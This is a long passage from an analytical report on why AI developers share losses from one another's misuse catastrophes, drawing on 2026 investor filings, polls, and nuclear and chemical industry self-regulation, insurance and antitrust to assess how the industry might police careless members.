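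If the nonprofits won, all five companies would face the same halt, whatever their safeguards. This makes the suit a purer example of *L* than anything the government did in 2026. The nonprofits also use company leaders' own warnings about AI as evidence, so developers that speak openly about the danger give their opponents more to quote. But staying silent would not have kept the companies out of court, since chatbot subscribers had sued several of them in September for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

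## What developers tell investors and what the public tells pollsters

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that a serious safety incident "involving any frontier AI" could hurt its business, even if its own models did no harm. Such an incident could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". This industry-wide harm is *L*, the shared loss in the five-firm model. The warning appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public, and is quoted in Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

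Anthropic also warned that it expects harm to its business if it is the culprit, that is, if its safeguards fail to stop an attacker. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company named malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure as examples of misuse, and added that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. The company doubted that any single insurer, or perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe. Much of *D*, the culprit's extra loss, would then fall on the company itself, up to the point of bankruptcy.

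Anthropic also warned investors that its positions on AI safety could themselves provoke "disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. That risk was hardly hypothetical after the company's dispute with the Pentagon and the June order, and it suggests that being careful might not protect Anthropic. A developer that expects officials to punish it for its politics has less to gain from better safeguards.

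### What other developers disclosed

Microsoft's warning is the closest to Anthropic's. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft told investors that poor AI practices "by Microsoft or others" could cause incidents that make people less willing to accept AI. It also warned that governments might restrict the development, release or "cross-border access" of advanced models on safety or national security grounds. The Commerce Department had just restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models on those grounds.

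In its own 2026 prospectus, SpaceX, whose AI division makes the chatbot Grok, warned that new laws could "delay or halt deployment" of systems that use its AI products. It gave more space to existing problems, including investigations into whether people had used its products to make sexualized images of children. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned more generally in its annual report for 2025 that unintended uses of its AI tools could lead to lawsuits, damage to its brand and closer regulatory scrutiny.

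| Company | Whose failure the AI warning covers | What governments might do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Any frontier developer's | Respond with sweeping regulation |
| Microsoft | Its own or another company's | Restrict the development, release or foreign use of advanced models |
| SpaceX | Mainly its own | Delay or halt new systems, or force it to drop features |
| Alphabet | Its own | Impose penalties and costly rules |

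The differences may reflect timing more than opinion. Alphabet wrote its report before the June order, and Microsoft finished its report afterward. Microsoft's reference to other companies also predates fears of AI-enabled mass murder. In 2018, it told investors that controversial data practices "by Microsoft or others" could make people less willing to accept AI.

### How much a risk factor reveals

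Lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. If a company leaves a material risk out of its registration statement, investors who lose money can sue without proving that it meant to mislead them. An unnecessary warning does the company almost no harm. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* points out that these lists protect companies from liability and don't imply that every outcome on them is likely.

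A risk factor also gives neither a probability nor an amount. A company's lawyers could write the same sentence whether the company saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 billion to a backlash or an even chance, though its expected loss would be $100 million in the first case and $50 billion in the second.

The length of a company's risk section is a little more informative. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that companies facing greater risks write more about them, so these sections are not pure boilerplate. But Anthropic also has unusual finances and governance to explain, and extra pages on those topics are not evidence about the risk of backlash.

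Readers of the filing disagree about its tone. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in history. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety, found much of the filing repetitive in a close reading titled *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to play these down, because investors might pay less for a firm that promised to give up profits. The filing is therefore an unreliable guide to how much Anthropic's managers worry.

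Managers' decisions would be better evidence of how seriously a firm takes the risk. A firm that took it seriously might delay a profitable model, tie executives' pay to safety test results, or buy as much insurance as it could find. Mills notes that Anthropic admitted to a conflict: its success depends on having the best models, and their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers only the harm AI could do to shareholders, not to everyone else. This is true of any prospectus, but Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects. In principle, they could spend much more on safeguards than fear of backlash alone would justify. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty in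 Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated.

Anthropic cautioned that its own statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", and the nonprofits that sued it and four other companies in November did cite warnings from the companies' leaders.

### Planning for the day after

Executives' private preparations are better evidence of what they believe. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on October 9 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were working through what would happen after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months.

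OpenAI confirmed that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios but denied that it treats those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Most of the account therefore comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted to influence the politics they were describing.

OpenAI's denial matters because a company that considers a catastrophe inevitable has less reason to prevent one. Suppose a large firm in the five-firm example believes there is an 80 percent chance that somebody else will cause a backlash this year, whatever it does. Preventing its own catastrophe then saves it, on average, only a fifth of *L*. The loss it expects from enabling a catastrophe falls from 150 to 70, so it cuts its yearly spending on safeguards from 1.10 to 0.34, and its risk of enabling one rises from 0.67 percent to 1.4 percent.

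The planners assumed that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down, but they saw three obstacles to a shutdown. Many members of Congress don't understand the technology. The economy depends on the construction of AI infrastructure, so a halt could cause serious damage. And people have already downloaded open-weight models that no American law can recall. Curi adds that most cybersecurity professionals see AI defenses as the only answer to those models, which would give developers something to sell after an attack.

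These obstacles make an open-ended halt to all AI less likely, but they would do little to protect a single company. A recent case in South Korea shows how uneven the consequences could be. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, a hacker from China used Chinese AI tools, including DeepSeek's models, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker also asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. If a similar attack had shut down American banks, U.S. officials could have blocked Claude Code but not downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models.

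The planning consists mainly of educating members of Congress. Executives know that no AI law can pass now, but they want to influence the one that leaders will turn to after a catastrophe. They are, in effect, preparing what Kingdon called an accompaniment. They may well succeed, because frightened legislators with little expertise will need someone to give them a draft.

Successful lobbying would weaken the threat, though. If a large firm expected its lobbying to halve *L*, it would spend 0.69 a year on safeguards instead of 1.10. The public would lose less from this if the law the companies prepared also prevented later attacks. Curi reports that a mandatory kill switch on advanced AI has some industry support, but it would be of limited use against an attacker.

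One Democratic aide expected Washington to set party differences aside in a real crisis, as it did during COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. Developers may find the comparison encouraging, because Congress moved quickly to rescue businesses in both crises.

Executives were worried before this planning began. In *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, Tangermann describes a report in *The Economist* that AI chief executives worry about a disaster that would turn the public against AI as Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power. He also quotes Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, who compares the danger to the *Hindenburg*, the German airship that burned in 1937, killing 36 people and destroying interest in airships.

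The airship comparison leaves out the airplane, which was about to carry passengers across the Atlantic much faster. People could give up airships without giving up flying. AI has no such replacement coming, so people who gave it up after a disaster would have to do without what it does. Still, chief executives who believe the comparison could become more careful, even if it is wrong.

### Anthropic's proposal for blocking unsafe models

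In June 2026, Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which describes the kind of law it wants (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic argued that governments should ultimately be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk. It offered several options for this power and suggested that governments could start with lighter rules. It was more definite about the duties of developers, who would have to test their models, publish the results, report serious incidents within 15 days and let independent evaluators publish criticism.

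The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Under one option, a government agency could act against a developer in four situations:

- The developer had not published the required safety documents or evaluations.
- Its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
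- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already on sale.

Anthropic also listed possible limits on this power. The agency might have to go to court, though it could act provisionally if a catastrophe were imminent, and it might have to treat equally capable models alike. The June order against Anthropic's models had no such limits.

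A law like this would help preserve the incentive to take care, because officials could block a careless developer without stopping its rivals, and part of *L* would become *D*. If the shift went as far as it did in the share prices after Bhopal, each developer would take most of the care that was best for the industry out of self-interest. Anthropic also proposed that following the rules should not make a company immune from lawsuits, so it did not ask for the kind of protection Congress gave gun makers.

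The plan has a large gap because it would exempt the small, careless firm in the five-firm example if that firm's revenue and research budget were low enough. Anthropic suggests replacing or supplementing the computing threshold with one based on a model's abilities, but that would not remove the exemption for small companies. After a catastrophe, Congress could also ignore the framework and pass a much less targeted law.

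### What Americans say about AI

Whether Congress does so depends partly on public opinion of AI, which was negative well before any catastrophe. *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation*, a Brookings commentary from May 2025, cited a survey in which 72 percent of American adults had concerns about AI. It also observed that Republicans and Democrats were less divided on technology than on most issues.

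The word "concerns" can cover many things, including deadly viruses and poor homework. Three other polls from 2025 asked more specific questions. The Pew Research Center asked how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group, asked about a trade-off between rules and speed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asked about AI more capable than humans.

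| Poll | US adults | Main result | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% were more concerned than excited | 10% were more excited than concerned |
| Gallup, April and May 2025 | 3,128 | 80% wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly | 9% wanted faster development even with fewer rules |
| Future of Life Institute, September and October 2025 | 2,000 | 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever | 5% wanted fast, unregulated development |

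In the same Gallup survey, 60 percent of respondents distrusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, and only 2 percent trusted it fully.

The Gallup result on rules is the most useful of these because the question included a downside, slower development. But most people don't own shares in an AI company, so slower development wouldn't hurt them. The question also combined safety with data security, so someone who worried only about privacy would have given the same answer as someone who feared bioweapons. The Future of Life Institute's question was closer to a moratorium, but it concerned a technology that people couldn't yet use. Neither poll shows support for withdrawing existing products.

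All three polls also predate the events of 2026. That September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described AI labs "in full panic" over the public's dislike of AI, even before the warnings from Anthropic's researchers spread. The labs most feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the midterm elections. The parties didn't, which suggests that executives can overestimate a backlash as well as underestimate one.

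### Whether one failure counts against all AI

A spillover requires people to blame AI in general rather than one company's model. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested something close to this in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. Participants read that either an AI system or a person had made a mistake in a public service, such as the award of disability benefits. They then estimated how likely another AI system, or another person, was to make a similar mistake.

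People generalized more from the AI's mistake than from the person's. The researchers attributed this to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are. The finding extends Tirole's idea of collective reputation to AI, and it suggests that a careful developer would have trouble convincing the public that its models were different.

These experiments involved ordinary errors, with no attacker to share the blame, and measured expectations of further mistakes rather than support for new laws. A closer test would describe the same power cut to every participant and vary only the cause: human hackers, hackers using a jailbroken chatbot, or an AI system that malfunctioned. The difference in support for a moratorium between the last two groups would show how much an attacker's presence protects the industry. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference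 of five percentage points.

Even that experiment would measure how people react to reading about an attack, and people who had spent a week without water because of one would probably react more strongly.

### Opinion, votes and daily use

Strong public support for a law doesn't always get it passed. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks for all gun buyers. In April 2013 a bill to expand the checks won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Opponents of background checks were more likely than supporters to choose their senators on that issue.

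AI may be in a similar position. If 80 percent of Americans already want safety rules, an attack can't add many more supporters. But it could change how much people care, which most polls measure badly. Candidates will have more to fear once many voters say they would change their vote over AI, and then do so.

Polls also can't predict how long anger would last. Support for nuclear power hardly changed in the year after Fukushima, and American air travel recovered from most of its sudden drop after September 11 within five months. A developer can wait out a few bad months far more easily than a law that outlasts the anger.

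Public support for restrictions may also fall once people lose AI tools they use. Using a survey in which Americans chose between money and access to AI tools, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that users would want an average of $98 a month to give up generative AI. For a user who valued it at that amount, a six-month halt would be equivalent to losing nearly $600. But a few people who depend on AI for their work could account for much of the total. Axios reported that most people found AI only modestly useful, like a better search engine, so many voters might barely miss it, though their employers might miss it much more.

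### Data centers and local opposition

Opposition to data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, shows that an industry can lose public acceptance without a catastrophe. Residents object to higher electricity bills, noise, and the use of water and land. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project that local reporters had linked to Amazon. The next month Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis shortly before a council vote, and in October Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin.

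Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects between late March and June 2025, up from $64 billion in the previous ten months or so. These figures overstate the loss because they include the full value of projects that were only delayed. Developers can also move their projects. The company behind the Tucson project soon pursued it on land outside the city limits.

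Anthropic listed opposition to data centers among its risks, and Microsoft told investors that it faces "state and local moratoriums" and increasingly coordinated campaigns across different places. According to Axios, the speed of the change in public opinion alarmed the labs.

The issue has also begun to influence elections. In November 2025 two Democrats each won more than 60 percent of the vote for seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices. Republicans had held every seat for years. The Democrats had campaigned against rising bills and the demands of data centers. Bills had risen for other reasons too, including cost overruns at the Vogtle nuclear plant, so the result was only partly about AI.

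These residents didn't need to fear a bioweapon to object, and many would have opposed any warehouse. Their resistance is therefore weak evidence about how people would react to an attack. It also reduces the part of *L* that an attack would cause, because developers have already lost some sites to local opposition.

However, local opponents already have organizations, lawyers and sympathetic officials, and they know how to stop a permit. After an AI-enabled attack, they could use the public's fear at the next council meeting, long before Congress agreed on a bill. They would target any company that wanted to build nearby, including those whose models had nothing to do with the attack.

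## How industries have tried to restrain careless members

A company that could lose billions because of a rival's failure has good reason to monitor that rival. American nuclear operators created their own inspectorate for this reason in 1979, and chemical companies adopted a shared code of conduct ten years later. The inspectorate probably made reactors safer. The code did little to reduce pollution, but after its introduction, an accident at one company did less damage to other companies' share prices. The arrangements AI developers have made so far look more like the chemical industry's code than the nuclear inspectorate.

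### Inspectors from other plants

After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear executives realized that trouble at any American plant would hurt them all. Barnett and King quote the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), who said that each license holder was "a hostage of each other licensee". Joseph Rees used the idea for the title of his 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*.

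INPO is a nonprofit whose 22 members include every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States. It has an annual budget of about $110 million and roughly 375 staff, some on loan from the utilities. INPO describes its methods in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. A team visits each plant about every two years. The largest reviews involve 18 to 25 experts, who watch crews handle simulated emergencies and examine everything from maintenance to fire protection. They judge the plant against standards that often go beyond the law, and INPO grades it from 1 (the best) to 5.

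The utility's chief executive hears the results at a meeting when the visit ends. INPO keeps the reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly, but it sends copies to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together. Poor results can raise a member's premiums.

If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive approaches the company's chief executive and then its board. INPO can also suspend the company's membership. If INPO learns that a utility has not reported a plant's violation of federal rules, it makes sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds out. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant by 2000, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

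The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows both the strength of this pressure and its limits. The NRC closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO later wrote to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, describing a history of "serious performance problems" dating from a December 1984 evaluation. INPO had also taken its complaints to a committee of the company's board. The company's chairman and president both left in 1988. INPO had spotted trouble more than two years before the shutdown, but the owner did not fix it until the regulator had closed the plant.

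### The Price-Anderson system

Reactor owners also share the bill for a large accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to protect investors from ruinous claims and make sure victims could collect some money. The operator is liable even if no one can prove it was at fault. Today the owner of each large reactor must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The total, about $16.3 billion, is also the limit on liability. Congress would decide whether to provide more.

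An owner pays the same amount per reactor wherever the accident happens. A company with one reactor would therefore cover only about 1 percent of the shared layer even if it caused the accident, which gives it little extra reason to be careful. The owners of the other 94 reactors would cover the rest, so they have a reason to inspect that company's plant.

Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, argues that this mutual insurance led the industry to create INPO, but the amounts involved make that doubtful. In 1979 an owner's contribution was capped at $5 million per reactor, and claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, too little to trigger the shared layer. Executives had more to fear from the NRC, which could stop them from operating. Devanney argues more convincingly that, although INPO membership is voluntary in theory, an American plant would find it nearly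 impossible to get insurance without it.

### How much credit INPO deserves

Reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) reports that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90 percent between 1980 and 1995. The median plant's capability factor, roughly the share of its maximum output it was able to produce, reached a record 82.6 percent in 1995 and is now above 93 percent. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979.

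But the NRC had also tightened its rules and stationed resident inspectors at the plants after Three Mile Island. Even *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade body, NEI, credits INPO alongside the utilities' own safety culture, a strong regulator and rules that concentrate on the largest risks. Owners also had a commercial reason to improve, since they could sell no electricity from a reactor that shut down unexpectedly.

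Researchers cannot easily separate these causes. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. Because the grades are secret, nobody outside the industry can check whether a bad grade leads a plant to improve.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO or the NRC catching it.

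INPO probably still deserves a good share of the credit. It spreads lessons from each plant's mishaps to all the other plants, and members must act on its most serious warnings. But it has always worked alongside a regulator that can close a plant, so its record is weak evidence of how an industry would police itself without one.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar motive. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable view of it fell from 30 to 14 percent. The Bhopal disaster did much of the damage to its reputation, and had also briefly lowered other chemical companies' stock prices. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

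The program had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. One code called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and each company decided how large its reduction would be. Companies also graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements.

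In *Policing Pollution*, Cunningham (1994), an early critic of the program, identified collective action problems, meaning each company could enjoy the industry's better reputation while leaving the work to others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds two related dangers: adverse selection, in which the worst companies join to hide among better ones, and moral hazard, in which members relax their efforts once the label protects them.

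King and Lenox tested these fears with the federal Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories report their emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and industry.

Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known ones. Members then improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so there is only weak evidence that the program made members worse, but stronger evidence that it failed to make them better. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members did not improve faster than other companies.

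The comparison has weaknesses, because members may simply have reported their emissions more honestly, and routine pollution is a poor guide to the risk of another Bhopal. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents instead, and found in 2013 that plants owned by members had substantially fewer of them. Responsible Care may therefore have worked better against sudden disasters, which frightened executives most, than against everyday emissions.

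The association later tightened Responsible Care. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman responded to the research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security program with outside verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal government report said his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the program.

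### Less damage to competitors

Responsible Care did better at protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King studied 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone. Using a sample of 735 companies, they measured how other companies' shares moved in the five days after each accident. Before Bhopal, a typical accident cost companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 percent, and afterward it was negligible.

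The improvement came mainly when the accident happened at a member company. Members were no better protected than outsiders from another company's accident, so a company could stay out of the program and still benefit. This helps explain why *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, a study of ten years of chemical industry data, found that companies seemed to join to maintain a program that helped the whole industry, rather than to gain an advantage reserved for members.

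Barnett and King think openness was the reason. Members gave thousands of plant tours, told neighbors about the risks and helped one another respond to emergencies, so an accident no longer came as such a shock. Barnett and King checked that investors were not just forgetting Bhopal. But Congress and federal agencies also wrote new rules on chemical accidents in those years, and investors may have worried less about a crackdown because one had already happened.

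Together, the two studies are better news for shareholders than for the public. In the five-firm model of underinvestment in care, a program like this lowers *L*, the loss that every firm suffers from a backlash, but does little to reduce the risks that cause it. Each firm therefore has less reason to spend on safeguards. The same could happen if AI companies jointly reassured the public without also checking one another's work.

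### What the Frontier Model Forum can require

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion piece for Live Science, Bhardwaj describes the largest AI companies as hostages of one another and recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model. The AI companies' nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to develop safety practices and share information. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about flaws in their safeguards, attempts at misuse and dangerous new abilities.

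The forum admits only companies that build frontier models and commit to safety work. It can therefore reject applicants, but its founding terms gave it no inspectors or power to fine members.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier Model Forum as founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every American reactor operator | Roughly 130 to 180 chemical companies | Four companies, then six |
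| Who checks them | Visiting experts, many from other utilities | The companies themselves | Nobody on the forum's behalf |
| What a careless member faces | Bad grades, higher premiums, pressure on its board, suspension | Offers of help, and expulsion in theory | Exclusion |
| Regulator behind it | The NRC can close a plant | Environmental agencies, but nobody needed the program's approval to operate | No general licensing of AI in the United States |

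AI developers have a clear advantage because there are few of them. An inspectorate would also be cheap. If the five firms in the model paid for a body with INPO's budget, it would only have to lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points to cover its cost.

AI developers can partly observe each other's conduct, because a company can try to jailbreak a rival's chatbot as easily as any customer can. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Amazon's report to the government about Anthropic's model in June 2026 was also a form of policing, though harsher than INPO's, which lets a utility report its own violations first. Outsiders cannot see how well a developer watches for suspicious accounts or protects its models from theft, so inspectors would need access to the company to check.

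Peer inspection would be harder to arrange among AI developers than in nuclear power. When INPO began, most utilities had local monopolies and lost nothing by showing a distant utility how they ran a plant. An AI developer would worry that visiting experts might take home ideas for a better model. INPO has kept working after some states opened their electricity markets to competition, so rivalry does not make inspection impossible. But AI developers have more to lose by sharing what they know, because a better model can win customers, while electricity is the same whichever plant produces it.

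Penalties are the largest gap. In the five-firm example, a firm that agreed to the level of safeguards that is best for the group but then returned to the level that is best for itself would gain $0.57 billion a year. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed $1.14 billion to make cheating unprofitable. Embarrassment in front of other chief executives might serve as part of that penalty, but probably not all of it.

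Independence from industry lobbying also matters. The presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling urged the oil industry to set up its own version of INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's warning that the industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". In its chapter on changing the industry, *Safety is not proprietary*, the commission also called for more effective government oversight. Oil companies created a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but put it inside API, their main lobbying group. INPO, by contrast, avoids promoting nuclear power in the media or in Congress, because that could make its judgments less credible.

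### Calls for outside restraint

Some people at the leading AI companies doubt that the industry can restrain itself. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose limits on everyone. They mainly feared losing control of AI rather than misuse, but in both cases a company that slows down alone may simply lose customers to a rival.

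The Trump administration rejected the idea. "We can't pause," said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, because China would not.

The companies may also be unwilling to accept much outside restraint. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Responsible Care lacked audits in its first decade. American reactor operators have reported their incidents to INPO for decades. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the company did not yet have a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents but was working on one.

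### Antitrust limits

Competition law makes it risky for companies to restrain themselves jointly. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to produce less. Good intentions are not much of a defense, and in 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. King and Lenox list antitrust law among the reasons the chemical association could do so little to punish its members.

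On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to state facts that suggest an actual agreement, so similar speeches alone will not be enough. Companies are also generally free to lobby together for new laws. But even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, because a company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damages.

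Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work need not wait for one. Whether companies need a waiver depends on what they want to do. Telling a rival about a new jailbreak carries little legal risk because both companies remain free to compete. An agreement to delay a model until every company has better safeguards is much closer to what antitrust law forbids, so a waiver would matter in that case.

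In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about exempting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their opposition is reasonable, because companies could use a safety exemption to keep prices high or newcomers out. The Defense Production Act already offers narrower protection. It gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. Federal officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. A similar agreement on AI would let officials supervise the companies' discussions, although the current administration has shown little interest in slowing AI developers.

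### Insurance and shared funds

An insurer can penalize carelessness without any agreement among competitors. Trout and the law professor Gabriel Weil both favor compulsory insurance. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil argues that an auditor chosen by the developer has a conflict of interest, while an insurer can lose its own money if it misjudges the risk.

Whether such a scheme makes developers more careful depends on its details. Suppose the five large firms each contributed $10 billion to a fund, modeled on Price-Anderson, to cover the $50 billion that the firm responsible for a catastrophe would otherwise lose alone. Each firm would then lose $110 billion after any catastrophe, including one it had caused. The fund would compensate victims more reliably, but each firm would cut its yearly spending on safeguards from $1.10 billion to $0.79 billion, and its risk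 of causing a catastrophe would rise from 0.67 to 0.91 percent.

An insurer that charged each firm according to its risk would avoid this. A firm with no safeguards and a 2 percent risk would pay $1 billion a year for the same $50 billion of cover, and one with a 0.67 percent risk would pay $0.33 billion. Each firm would then have as much reason to take care as if it had no insurance.

But the insurer has to be able to tell the two firms apart. Nuclear insurers can learn from INPO's reports and decades of minor mishaps, whereas nobody has yet seen an AI misuse catastrophe. The federal government already requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That would be a start, because the estimates would show how large the losses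 might be and who would bear them. They would reveal less about which developer was most likely to cause a disaster, which an insurer needs to know to set a fair premium.

The size of the potential losses is another obstacle. Anthropic has told investors that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe. Price-Anderson caps liability at about $16 billion, which leaves victims dependent on Congress for the rest. For five AI companies to raise the same sum, each would have to contribute more than $3 billion. The largest could do that, but a startup might go bankrupt when its contribution came due, so a fund would need to collect from smaller companies in advance.

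### Developers who will not join

INPO membership is not formally compulsory, but a nuclear operator that stayed out would struggle to stay in business. A reactor needs a license, which requires $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site as well as liability cover. The NRC also accepts training programs accredited through INPO as meeting its own rules.

An AI developer in the United States needs no license or insurance to release a model. The small company in the five-firm example may be the one most worth inspecting, because it has too little at stake to spend the $2.1 billion a year that would be best for the group.

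The large firms could pay to bring the small firm's yearly risk down from 2 percent to about 0.24 percent. This would save the four of them $7 billion a year in expected losses, more than three times the cost. INPO similarly gives the weakest nuclear plants priority for help. Large AI companies could give smaller developers free tools for detecting misuse, or tell them about new jailbreaks. This works only if the small developer wants to be safer but lacks the money. A developer that attracts customers by refusing fewer requests would turn the help down.

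Large companies could pressure such a developer by denying it computing power or refusing to sell its models through their cloud services. If they did so together, they would risk another antitrust suit, this time for organizing a boycott. The government could apply pressure with less legal risk by requiring membership or insurance for federal contracts. That would matter to companies that sell to federal agencies, but much less to a foreign developer or a publisher that gives its models away.

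Open-weight models are the hardest case, because a publisher that later joined an inspection scheme could not recall the copies already in circulation. A forum of six companies can make its members' models harder to misuse, but those members may still face a crackdown if the next attack involves a non-member's model.
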